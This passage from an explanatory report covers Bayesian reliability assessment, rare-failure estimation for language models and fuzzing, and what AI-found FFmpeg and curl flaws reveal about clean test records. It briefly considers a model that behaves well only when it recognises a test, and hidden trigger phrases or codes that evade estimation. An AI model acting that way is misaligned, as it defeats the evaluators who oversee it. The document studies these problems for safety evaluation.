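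They also warn that the method is conservative only for a particular claim and statistical model. A prior that is the worst case for one claim may be mild for another. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, give an example from self-driving cars, where a safety monitor can fail by braking for no reason or by not braking when it should. If the log records only that the monitor failed, not how, even an assessor who tries to use the log cautiously can end up dangerously optimistic. Their calculations assume that someone has correctly decided which outcomes were failures, so they don't cover a faulty oracle.

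### Correlated tests

Further clean results can again lower confidence if the assessor doubts that the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, represent this doubt with a model by the statistician Jerome Klotz. Its two unknowns are the probability that the system fails a test and the probability that it fails again immediately after a failure. If the two are equal, the tests are independent. If the second is higher, failures and successes both come in clusters.

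In the extreme case, the result of the first test determines the results of all the others. A system with a failure rate slightly above one in 10,000 then has almost a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests, so a million clean results are no stronger evidence of reliability than one. Salako and Zhao suggest two ordinary reasons why successes might cluster like this in an unreliable system: the tests may be unrepresentatively easy, or the oracle may be missing failures.

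They considered three assessors who were initially between 60% and 83% confident that a system met a limit of one failure in 10,000 demands. Each assessor assigned a 5% probability to positive correlation between successive results, and another 5% to negative correlation, in which successes and failures tend to alternate. In all three cases, the worst-case confidence rose with the first clean tests, then declined towards zero. The decline was due entirely to the doubt about positive correlation. Doubt about negative correlation made no visible difference, because a long run of successes is already strong evidence against it.

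A companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), shows that the same thing happens when the assessor states only a few beliefs about the failure rate. For the assessor who was 75% sure of a rate no worse than one in 100,000, and who has a 5% belief in positive correlation, the paper's formula gives a worst-case confidence that peaks at 90% after about 36,000 clean tests. It falls to 85% after 100,000 and 9% after 500,000, and never reaches the 99% that 39,000 independent tests would have provided.

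Much smaller doubts about independence can matter. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, 100,000 clean tests support 99% confidence in a failure rate below about one in 21,000 if the assessor is certain the tests are independent. If the assessor gives a third of one percent probability to positive correlation, the same record supports 99% confidence only in a rate below about one in ten. The clean record raises the probability of correlation to about 1%. If the tests are correlated, the record is almost as likely with a failure rate of one in 100 as with one in 10,000, so the assessor can't set a useful limit with 99% confidence.

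As in the example with blind tests, the possibility that the system has no faults prevents the decline in confidence. Salako and Zhao consider a nuclear protection system simple enough that an assessor is 70% sure it has no faults. Clean tests never lower the worst-case confidence in such a system, but with a 5% belief in positive correlation, that confidence levels off at 93%. The assessor would need another kind of evidence to raise it further. They argue that self-driving software can't benefit from this because it relies on imperfect machine learning to do a complicated job, so nobody should expect it to be free of faults.

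For such software, a few failures can eventually give more confidence than none. Their example is a fleet of self-driving cars whose makers want to show fewer than one fatal event per 100 million miles. The worst-case confidence eventually declines if the fleet never has a fatal event, but confidence can approach certainty if it has a few among a very large number of safe miles.

This is because a failure among many successes rules out the extreme form of correlation, in which a system passes every test or fails every test. In the example with blind tests, a recorded failure would also prove that the tests could detect one. Failures are still not good news in general, because each one greatly increases the number of safe miles needed for a given level of confidence, and failures in a row increase it further. If the failures are isolated and the assessor's belief in positive correlation is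 at least as strong as the initial belief that the system is very reliable, the worst-case confidence is zero and no amount of further driving will change it.

These figures come from the most pessimistic prior that fits the assessor's stated beliefs, which may not be the prior the assessor actually holds. A worst-case confidence near zero therefore means that the assessor hasn't yet given a reason to dismiss an explanation under which the system is unsafe, not that the system is probably unsafe. The Klotz model is also a simplification, since it keeps the correlation the same throughout testing and treats all failures alike.

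Assessors of language models often assume that a model's successes and failures on different tasks are independent and identically distributed, which Salako and Zhao question. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, defines a model's reliability on this assumption.

### Unanimous witnesses

The same reversal can occur outside software. In *Too good to be true* (2016), Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues apply the idea to police identity parades, in which a witness tries to pick out a criminal from a row of people. They estimate from an experiment with staged crimes that a witness picks the suspect 52% of the time if the suspect is guilty and 13% of the time if not. They then suppose that 1% of parades are biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out, and that in a biased parade every witness has a 90% chance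 of picking the suspect, guilty or not.

If a suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent before an identity parade, and three witnesses all pick the suspect, the probability of guilt rises to 94%. A fourth matching identification lowers it to 92%, and after ten it is only 59%. Ten witnesses this unreliable should almost never all agree in a fair parade, so their agreement suggests that the parade was biased. As more witnesses agree, the probability of guilt falls towards the original 50% but not below it, because in this example a biased parade is equally likely for guilty and innocent suspects.

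In a blog post, *Too good to be true: when overwhelming mathematics fails to convince*, the statistician Andrew Gelman found the mathematics interesting but objected that the paper had no data on actual police line-ups. He also suspected that the result depended heavily on an assumption of independence. His criticism is fair with regard to the numbers, because the identification rates came from an experiment but Gunn and colleagues assumed the 1% and the 90%. A reader of the blog added that, even in a well-run parade, witnesses might all agree because they had noticed the same obvious feature, such as blond hair. That would still be a single cause affecting every witness, so ten witnesses would still provide much less evidence than ten independent ones.

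Gunn and colleagues also describe a case in which confidence stops rising but doesn't fall. Cryptographers often check that a large number is prime with a test that catches a non-prime at least three times in four, and they repeat it until the chance of error is negligible. But there is also a chance, about 2.6 in ten trillion over a month, that a memory error has altered the program so that it accepts every number. After about 21 rounds this is the larger risk, and further rounds hardly reduce the total. They don't lower confidence, however, because a true prime passes every round, just as a fault-free system passes every test.

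Some tests lose most but not all of their power. Gunn and colleagues consider this case for a laboratory test of where a Roman pot came from. As positive results accumulate, confidence in the pot's origin first falls, because the test is probably working badly. It later recovers, because even a poor test becomes convincing if it gives the same answer often enough.

### When the reversal occurs

A further clean result lowers confidence exactly when, given the record so far, an unsafe system was more likely than a safe one to produce it. This is rare early in testing, because the tests would expose most of the unsafe systems the assessor considers possible. It can happen once clean results have ruled those systems out, because the unsafe systems that remain are ones the tests can't expose, while a safe system should still fail now and then.

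How soon this happens depends on how many failures an acceptable system should have shown. A model that fails once in 10,000 prompts will nearly always pass a benchmark as short as AdvBench, so a clean result there is almost no evidence about whether the benchmark is blind. Red-teaming is different because the attacks are meant to be hard. If even an acceptable model should fail against one attack in 100, and an evaluator starts with the same 99% and 1% as in the first example, then confidence in safety is 39% after 500 attacks without a failure, about the same as after 50,000 ordinary tests.

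Confidence can end up below its starting point only if unsafe systems are also more likely to have tests that can't detect their faults, as in Littlewood and Wright's example. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would meet this condition, because it would be unsafe and its behaviour would hide that from the tests. If the fault in the tests is unrelated to the system, as when a technician has misconfigured the logging for every model, a long clean record can erase the confidence gained from earlier tests but can't push it below where it started.

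Confidence doesn't fall if the tests are independent and the oracle certainly works. It also can't fall if the claim is that the system has no faults. Littlewood and Wright prove this by noting that a perfect system always passes, so the probability that the system is perfect after a clean record is the earlier probability divided by the probability of a clean record, which is never more than 1. If the claim is only that failures are rare, a substantial belief that the system is fault-free limits how far confidence can fall but doesn't always prevent a fall. Testers who can't credibly hold that belief can plant known faults in the system. If their tests catch these faults, they can largely rule out that the tests miss faults of that kind.

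## Estimating failures too rare to observe

Testers who draw inputs at random and record only passes and failures need about three billion clean tests to rule out a failure rate of one in a billion. Statisticians can estimate such rates from far fewer tests, but they need either a rough idea of where failures are more likely or a score for how close each test came to failing, and a clean pass-or-fail record contains neither. A near miss is a test that passed with a score close to failure.

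### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, testers test more often where failures are more likely, then correct their estimate for the oversampling. Suppose one in 1,000 messages to a chatbot is in a certain rare language. The chatbot fails on 1% of those messages and on no others, so its overall failure rate is one in 100,000. A random sample of 10,000 messages has a 90% chance of showing no failures.

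Testers who suspect the rare language could make it half of their sample of 10,000 messages. They would see about 50 failures in those 5,000 messages. Because such messages are 500 times as common in the test as in real use, each failure counts as 1/500 of a failure. The 50 failures therefore count as 0.1 failures in 10,000 messages, or one in 100,000, which is the correct rate. In general, the weight of an input is its probability in use divided by its probability in the test.

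The estimate is right on average as long as every input that could fail has some chance of being tested, but the estimate from a single sample can be far off. If the chatbot also fails on one in 50,000 messages in common languages, its true failure rate is about three in 100,000. The 5,000 common-language messages in the test have a 90% chance of missing this second fault, which would leave the estimate near one in 100,000. If the test caught one such failure, that failure would have a weight of about 2 and raise the estimate to 21 in 100,000. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, calls this problem under-coverage.

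If all 10,000 tests pass, importance sampling gives an estimate of exactly zero. The rule of three still gives a separate upper bound for each group. The rare language can contribute at most six failures per ten million messages. The testers have better evidence about the language they suspected than 10,000 random tests would give them, but their bound for all other messages is six in 10,000, twice the bound from random tests.

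### Learning from weaker systems

Testers usually don't know where failures are more likely. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) found out by studying weaker versions of the system. They trained agents, programs that learn by trial and error, to drive a simulated car without hitting a wall and to keep a simulated human body standing. The median agent on the standing task fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would have needed over 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing it fall at least once, more than its entire training had used.

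The agents failed much more often earlier in training, and Uesato and colleagues used those failures to train a neural network to predict how dangerous a starting situation is. To find a failure, they drew many random situations and ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted danger. To estimate the failure rate, they used importance sampling weighted towards the dangerous situations.

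| Goal | Random testing (episodes) | Guided testing (episodes) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure, driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Find one failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the rate, driving | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Estimate the rate, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

The first two rows are medians over five agents, and the last two give the number of tests needed to estimate the true rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time. The savings are smaller for estimating a rate than for finding a failure because a search can stop at the first failure, while an estimate has to cover every kind of failure.

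The method assumes that strong agents fail in ways related to how weak ones fail, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that it is insufficient when this assumption is false. They also tried simply replaying the situations in which an agent had failed during training. For one humanoid agent, the replays produced no failures, although the agent could still fall.

Eight years later, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, deliberately made the weaker system. They began with 313 plainly worded harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five models, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. With so many samples, the judge's errors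 matter, since wrongly flagging one harmless answer in 10,000 would be enough to mark 63% of the requests as having produced a harmful answer. Olmo's 17.9% is well below that, which suggests that the judge erred less often, at least on Olmo's answers.

To avoid such heavy sampling, Angell and colleagues shifted the model's internal activations in a direction that makes harmful answers more likely. They sampled from this unsafe version and weighted each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than random sampling, and could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. However, each estimate applies to one wording of one request, and minor rewording sometimes changed the probability by several orders of magnitude.

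### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting, which Kahn and Harris described in 1951 in work on particle transmission, breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones and multiplies their probabilities. Suppose one input in ten reaches a first danger level, one in ten of those reaches a second, and so on through six levels, and three in ten of the inputs that reach the sixth level fail. The failure rate is then three in ten million. The method needs a graded score of how close each input comes to failure, but no prior idea of where the failures are.

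Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted the method to neural networks. Their score is negative when the network behaves correctly and reaches zero when it fails. For an image classifier, it can be the network's rating of the best wrong label minus its rating of the right one. The procedure is as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 random inputs and score them.
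2. Set a level that the top tenth reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 10,000 again. Then change each copy in many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it below the level.
4. Score the new inputs, set a higher level and repeat until the level reaches zero. Multiply the fractions that survived each round.

They tried splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Other researchers had specified 500 properties that the network should satisfy. Formal verification showed that it violated 172 of them on some inputs. Testing ten billion random inputs per property missed eight of the rarest violations. Splitting found all 172, typically in about three seconds per property, compared with three minutes for random testing.

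The first 10,000 inputs can all pass without harming the estimate, because the method works upwards from the near misses. If the network can't fail at all, though, the level keeps moving towards zero without reaching it. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the running estimate falls below a chosen cut-off, and report zero. A reported zero may mean that no failures exist, that they are rarer than the cut-off, or that the random steps never reached them. Webb and colleagues also warn that the method may be unsuitable against a capable attacker, who needs only one failing input, however rare.

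*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) reports that Norden and colleagues applied splitting to self-driving policies in 2019. Splitting was harder to apply to language models because text can't be changed by tiny amounts, the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter.

### Rare outputs of language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested estimation methods against known rates. For three small language models and eight kinds of random text, such as jumbled Python code, the methods had to estimate how often a given word-piece would be the model's top choice for what comes next. Wu and Hilton ran 4.3 billion inputs of each kind to establish the true rates, and picked word-pieces with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only about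 65,000 times, so random sampling would usually have produced no examples of the target.

Two of the methods are forms of importance sampling that search for inputs likely to produce the target. Another method can make an estimate without finding such an input. It records the model's final internal state on 65,000 inputs and splits each state into two uncorrelated parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part to form 4.3 billion artificial states, and estimates the target's probability as the fraction of these states that would produce it.

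On the largest model, the root-mean-square error was a factor of about 5 for the better importance-sampling method, 9 for the recombination method and 14 for the best constant guess. These figures make the methods look more accurate than they would be in real testing, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates of other word-pieces, which a real tester wouldn't know. They needed the adjustment partly because many raw estimates were zero. Recombination also treats the two parts as independent when they are only uncorrelated, and using many more samples didn't remove the resulting error.

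Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, returned to the same test without that adjustment and added multilevel splitting. They made the small random steps in the model's activations instead of its text. Their near-miss score is the model's rating of the target minus its highest rating of any other word-piece. Importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest targets, and recombination overestimated the rates, especially for those targets. Splitting's estimates were closest to the true rates on average but varied more, and some were severely low because the distribution fitted to the activations didn't match the real one.

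Splitting did better than recombination when Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, apart from a near tie on one model. When they penalised underestimates heavily, recombination did better because it mostly overestimated. A tester looking for catastrophic failures might therefore reasonably prefer recombination.

A single word-piece from a small model is very different from a dangerous answer, and other work in 2026 studied whole answers. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) samples complete texts by proposing edits to an answer and accepting or rejecting each one. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) have the original model write many answers at once. They periodically shift computation to the partly written answers for which the model's internal activations suggest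 a coming failure. Unlike Angell and colleagues' method, theirs doesn't need an unsafe version of the model.

### Forecasting from a small test set

A developer may also want to use a small test in which nothing went wrong to estimate how dangerous the worst query in a large deployment will be. Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, forecast this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a random answer to it shows the harmful behaviour. A query with an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 will pass almost any ordinary test, but it is far more likely to produce the behaviour than a query at one in a billion.

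The forecast uses extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). They assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the fraction of queries above a given score falls linearly as that score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the number of queries in the deployment.

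The line means that the worst query's −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% at least 10⁻⁴. Between those two points, −log₁₀ p falls by a third, from 6 to 4. Continuing the pattern gives about 2.7 for the worst of 10,000 queries, 1.8 for the worst of 100,000 and 1.2 for the worst of a million. The worst query in a million would therefore produce a harmful answer about 6.5% of the time, even though sampling one answer to each of the 1,000 test queries would almost certainly have turned up no harmful answers.

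Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, with up to 100,000 machine-written queries for each. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. The forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must therefore have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The average error fell from a factor of about 100 with 100 queries to about 20 with 1,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

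Most of these experiments used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a developer can compute in a single pass through the model but which excludes other wordings of the same information. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues instead sampled 100 or 500 answers per query and counted the harmful ones. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. But if the elicitation probability is below one in 1,000, 100 answers will usually contain no harmful ones, and if every query scores zero, there is no line to fit. Importance sampling can supply the missing scores, and Angell and colleagues used scores estimated this way to forecast the risk of unseen queries.

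The forecast also depends on very little data. Extreme-value methods use only the few highest observations, as *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) explains, so a test of 1,000 queries has an effective sample of ten. That makes it hard to check whether the straight line is the right shape. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) distinguishes heavy, exponential and bounded tails, and the straight line fits only exponential tails. If the tail is heavier, the forecast will tend to be too low.

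Jones and colleagues assumed that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and that attackers don't adapt to the model. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the forecast on real user messages marked as toxic, scoring each by the probability that the reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example with 250 test messages and 2,050 deployment messages, it was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude. One probable reason is that real messages are more varied than queries written by one model from one set of instructions.

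### Failures without near misses

Schwarzer and Niekum show mathematically that the forecast can be far too low when deployment contains a rare kind of input that the test set lacks, even if both come from the same distribution. In the forecasting example above, suppose one query in 100,000 contains a phrase that makes the model comply every time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of missing the phrase. If it does, the forecast for a million queries is still a worst case of 6.5%, but about ten of those queries will contain the phrase and get a harmful answer. A better formula would not help, because the test scores are the same as they would be if the phrase did not exist.

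Splitting fails on such a fault for a related reason. If the trigger is an eight-digit code, and seven correct digits have no more effect than none, the score doesn't rise as an input approaches the code. The search therefore drifts towards whatever else raises the score, and will probably either estimate the rate of some other failure or reach the cut-off and report zero. Importance sampling would work if the testers already suspected the code and could include it often. Earlier versions of the model would provide no evidence of the fault if they lacked the trigger. Steering the model towards harmful answers wouldn't reveal it either, since the estimate would correctly be low for every query the testers had thought to try.

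Near-miss scores thus depend on continuity, a property that Littlewood and Strigini pointed out is present in steel beams but not in software. The score must also measure closeness to the failure being estimated. In another of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, a model had to keep a password secret, and the score was the probability that its reply began with the password. One model leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 longer sampled replies. In 170 of those 388, the leak came only after the first word-piece, so the score did not measure how close the model was to leaking the password in that way.

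Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead of the forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large deployment set, and train the model to reduce the forecast's error. In the password experiment, this cut the squared error about 60-fold and made the worst leaks far less likely. A similar experiment with an agent that had to avoid traps in a grid gave a 14-fold reduction. But the training inputs have to include the rare kind, so the method doesn't apply to a trigger that nobody has thought of.

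Wu and Hilton give an example in which the probability of an output can be estimated even though searching for it is hopeless. If a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular code, and no input is detectably close to producing it. Yet anyone who knows how the function works can treat its output as random and estimate the probability as one in 2^256. Wu and Hilton hope that knowledge of a language model's internals will eventually allow similar estimates, and they offer their recombination method as an early attempt.

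## What years of clean fuzzing were worth

A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program many generated inputs and watches for crashes. It needs little human attention and can run for years, so software that has stopped crashing under it can build up a long clean record. Google's OSS-Fuzz service has fuzzed important open-source projects continuously since 2016. In 2026, AI models that read source code found flaws in some of the same projects, which gave a rare chance to check what those records had been worth.

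### How a coverage-guided fuzzer works

Purely random inputs rarely get far into a program. If a video player rejects every file that doesn't begin with the right four bytes, only one random file in 4.3 billion will pass the first check.

Most modern fuzzers are coverage-guided, meaning that they record which parts of the code each input runs and use that record to choose what to try next. They repeat a short loop, often thousands of times a second:

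1. Pick an input from a saved collection, which at first holds a few ordinary files.
2. Mutate it, for example by flipping a bit, overwriting a byte or splicing in part of another file.
3. Run the program on the result, and report any crash.
4. If the input reached code that no earlier input had reached, add it to the collection. Otherwise discard it.

Suppose the player checks the four bytes one at a time and stops at the first wrong one. An input with the right first byte runs more code, so the fuzzer keeps it and mutates it further. If each mutation sets one of the four bytes to a random value, each correct byte takes about 1,024 attempts. All four take about 4,100 if the fuzzer always works from its latest saved input. This resembles multilevel splitting, except that the fuzzer tracks progress by new code reached instead of a near-miss score.

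If the player compares all four bytes in a single step, an input with three correct bytes runs the same code as an input with none, so the fuzzer gets no guidance. Some fuzzers avoid this by splitting such comparisons into smaller ones, but they can't do that for every condition.

### Why running a line is not testing it

Developers often judge fuzzing by code coverage, the share of a program's code that the inputs have run. But a line can run correctly a million times and still contain a fault. For example, a line that divides a total by the number of entries in a file works for every file except an empty one. Once a fuzzer has tried a file with five entries, trying other numbers of entries doesn't increase coverage of that line. Mutation testing measures this weakness by planting small faults in the code and checking whether the tests catch them.

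What a fuzzer finds depends as much on its oracle, the check that decides whether a run failed, as on its inputs. A basic fuzzer detects only crashes and hangs. Testers usually add sanitizers, which stop the program when it misuses memory, because many memory errors don't cause a crash. Even with sanitizers, a fuzzer won't detect a bug that sends a user's password to the wrong server, because the program doesn't crash, hang or misuse memory.

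This blind spot is large in curl, a file-transfer program and library with an estimated 30 billion installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, had counted 81 confirmed vulnerabilities for 2026 by mid-November. Only 14 of them, or 17%, came from mistakes that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented, mostly the kind that sanitizers check for. Many of the other 67 leaked credentials or skipped a security check. A fuzzer that checked only for crashes could have triggered one of those vulnerabilities and still recorded a pass.

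### Fuzzing as species discovery

Even when the oracle works, testers need a way to judge how much a fuzzer has left to find. The computer scientist Marcel Böhme noticed that ecologists have a similar problem. After weeks of catching butterflies, they want to know how likely the next one is to be a species they haven't seen. In Böhme's framework, *STADS* (2018), each generated input is one catch. A species is any behaviour the tester chooses to distinguish, such as running a particular branch of the code, and one input can belong to several species.

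The chance that the next input shows something new is the discovery probability. Its Good-Turing estimate is

U = f₁ / n

where n is the number of inputs so far and f₁ is the number of behaviours that have appeared exactly once. If a fuzzer has run a million inputs and seen 20 behaviours once each, U is 0.00002, or one in 50,000.

The reasoning assumes that each input shows one behaviour. If one of the million inputs is removed at random, the chance that it showed something none of the others showed is 20 in a million. The next input is drawn from the same source, so its chance of showing something new is almost the same.

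According to the mathematician I. J. Good, Alan Turing developed the method while breaking Enigma codes during the Second World War. *STADS* cites a proof that the method's mean squared error is less than 1/n for n inputs, and concludes that it is quite accurate when n is large. For a million inputs, however, that bound allows a typical error of up to 0.001, which is 50 times the estimate in the example. The actual error is usually much smaller, but a count of 20 could easily have been 15 or 25 by chance.

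Residual risk is the chance that the next input will expose an error when no earlier input has. A first crash would be a new behaviour, so *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) uses the Good-Turing estimate as an upper bound on this risk. In the example, the bound is one in 50,000.

The rule of three gives a tighter bound from the same million clean inputs, about one in 333,000, if the inputs are independent. Good-Turing is still useful because it also shows whether the fuzzer is still discovering new behaviours. A campaign with 20,000 behaviours seen exactly once and a campaign with 20 could both have run a million inputs without a crash. The rule of three gives both the same bound, but the first fuzzer should still find a new behaviour about once every 50 inputs.

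Neither bound applies to an attacker's inputs, because both describe the next input that the same fuzzer would generate. In the example, 99.998% of further inputs should show only familiar behaviour, yet the fuzzer might have run just half of the program's code. An attacker could reach the other half on the first attempt, even if this fuzzer almost never would. If every behaviour seen so far has appeared at least twice, the Good-Turing estimate is zero, but that doesn't prove that no new behaviour remains to be found, just as a clean record doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero.

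### How guided fuzzing biases the estimate

Good-Turing assumes that every input comes from the same distribution, but a coverage-guided fuzzer keeps changing what it generates. When it reaches a rare branch, it saves the input and mutates it, and many of the mutated copies reach the same branch. A behaviour seen once is soon seen hundreds of times. This reduces the number of behaviours seen only once, which lowers the estimate, even though these runs may provide no information about the code the fuzzer hasn't reached.

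The chance of finding a particular bug also changes as the campaign goes on. Suppose the program in the four-byte example crashes once all four bytes are right. While the best saved input has two right bytes, no single mutation can cause the crash, so the residual risk is zero. Once the fuzzer finds the third byte and starts mutating that input, the risk rises to one in 1,024 per attempt. The clean results up to that moment are correct, but they can't be used to estimate the risk after it.

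Böhme and two colleagues named this problem adaptive bias in 2021. They found that estimators designed for unguided fuzzing greatly underestimate the discovery probability of a guided campaign. An engineer who stopped when the estimate fell below an acceptable limit might have needed to fuzz for orders of magnitude longer to bring the actual probability below it. Residual risk can still be estimated with the bias-correcting estimators that Böhme and his colleagues proposed, but simply dividing f₁ by n is unsafe for the fuzzers most people now use.

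### Why each new bug costs more

In 2020, Böhme and Brandon Falk measured how much more a fuzzer finds when it runs on more machines. They ran two coverage-guided fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. With twice as many machines, the fuzzers found the same known bugs in about half the time. But each fixed increase in the number of new bugs found in the same time required multiplying the number of machines, so the number of machines needed grew exponentially.

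One would expect this if bugs differ enormously in how often random mutation triggers them, because each doubling of effort would then uncover only another small group.

Suppose a project has been fuzzed for eight years, its code hasn't changed, and each doubling of the total effort reveals one more bug on average. The ninth year adds only about a sixth of a doubling, so it has an 84% chance of finding nothing. If no bugs were left, that chance would be 100%. The likelihood ratio between the two cases is therefore 0.84, so an extra year of clean fuzzing hardly changes the odds that bugs remain. Under the same assumption, extending the fuzzing to a total of 8,192 years on the same machines would reveal ten more bugs on average.

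Real projects keep changing, and fuzzing is good at catching mistakes in new code. The exponential growth in effort also applies to running more of the same fuzzer. Another method may easily find a bug that random mutation would trigger once in a thousand years, as happened with FFmpeg.

### The FFmpeg flaw

FFmpeg is a library that decodes video in browsers, phones and streaming services. By January 2014, when Google engineers Jurczyk and Coldwind (2014) published *FFmpeg and a thousand fixes*, Google had been fuzzing the library continuously for two years. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, had found a flaw in FFmpeg's decoder for H.264, one of the most common video formats. Attackers could have exploited the flaw since 2010.

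An H.264 decoder numbers the slices in each frame and keeps a table of which slice each small block of the picture belongs to. As AI CERTs explains, each table entry has 16 bits and starts at 65,535, which means "empty". The slice counter has 32 bits and no upper limit. Ordinary videos use only a few slices per frame, so the counter never gets near 65,535. But in a frame with 65,536 slices, numbered from zero, the last slice is number 65,535. The decoder then treats empty positions as part of that slice and writes a few bytes outside its reserved memory.

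The clash between the two numbers dates from 2003, and a 2010 rewrite made it exploitable. According to Anthropic, as reported by PiunikaWeb (2026), automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the problem.

If those had been five million independent inputs, the chance of triggering the flaw would be below one in 1.7 million by the rule of three. That overstates the evidence, because a single video can run the same line many times. More importantly, the bound would apply only to the kind of video the tools generated. An attacker who knew about the flaw could build a suitable frame and trigger it every time.

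Coverage did little to help the fuzzers get there. AFL, which made coverage-guided fuzzing popular, records roughly how often an input runs each branch, but it groups all counts of 128 or more together. A fuzzer that does this would rate a frame with 60,000 slices no higher than one with 200. Each slice also takes up several bytes, which makes the dangerous file large. Fuzzers tend to favor small files because they run faster. As with the eight-digit code that defeats multilevel splitting, there were no near misses that a fuzzer could detect.

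Mythos found the flaw by reading the source code, where the mismatch between a 16-bit table and a 32-bit counter is visible without decoding a single slice. Even so, according to AI CERTs, Anthropic ran the model on FFmpeg several hundred times, for roughly $10,000. Other teams soon found the same flaw with their own AI tools, but they already knew there was something to find.

The flaw was fairly mild, since writing a few stray bytes would probably only crash the player. InfoQ (2026) described a worse FFmpeg flaw, PixelSmash, which researchers used to run their own code on two kinds of server by uploading a 50 KB video. On a desktop computer, browsing to a folder that contains such a file can trigger the flaw, because the file manager decodes the video to make a thumbnail.

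Fuzzing can also miss flaws that small inputs trigger. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-SC8JK49A*, Mythos's report on FFmpeg's decoder for the Dirac format, describes a flaw that an 83-byte file triggers. The file's values make the decoder clear 18,432 bytes starting at the end of a reserved block of memory. There are about 10 to the power 200 possible files of that length, far too many to try.

*AI Agent Finds 21 FFmpeg Zero-Days Including Unauthenticated RCE*, in Daily Security Review, reports on a cheaper search of a different kind, in which the security company depthfirst found 21 flaws after spending about $1,000 on the analysis. Fuzzing had removed a great many bugs from FFmpeg, but the 16-year-old flaw was not the only one it had missed.

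### Bugs that outlived OSS-Fuzz

A 2023 study by Brandon Keller and two colleagues used 44,102 issues reported by OSS-Fuzz to measure how long bugs survive in the projects it tests. The median bug existed for 324 days, only about two of them after its discovery. These figures include only bugs that fuzzing eventually caught, so they don't measure how long other bugs last.

Some of the other bugs survive because the fuzzers never run the code that contains them. To fuzz a library, developers write harnesses, small programs that pass the fuzzer's data to one part of the library. In 2024, Antonio Morales of GitHub's Security Lab found 29 vulnerabilities in the media library GStreamer, which had been on OSS-Fuzz for about seven years. GStreamer had only two active harnesses, which reached about a fifth of its code, so the clean record was no evidence that the rest was free of bugs.

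That problem is easy to spot and fairly easy to fix, because a coverage report shows which code never ran. FFmpeg's H.264 flaw is more troubling because a coverage report would have shown that the tests ran the faulty line many times.

### A nearly clean scan of curl

The first results from curl suggested that years of fuzzing still matter when a strong AI model examines the code, although FFmpeg might suggest that they matter little. The curl project had fuzzed its code for years and run several conventional analysers. AI tools from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI had also led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in the eight to ten months before May 2026.

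Someone with access to Mythos then used it to scan curl's 178,000 lines of code, as Stenberg described in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). The scan's report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and the fifth was a bug but not a vulnerability. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with few false alarms, and listed no memory-safety vulnerabilities.

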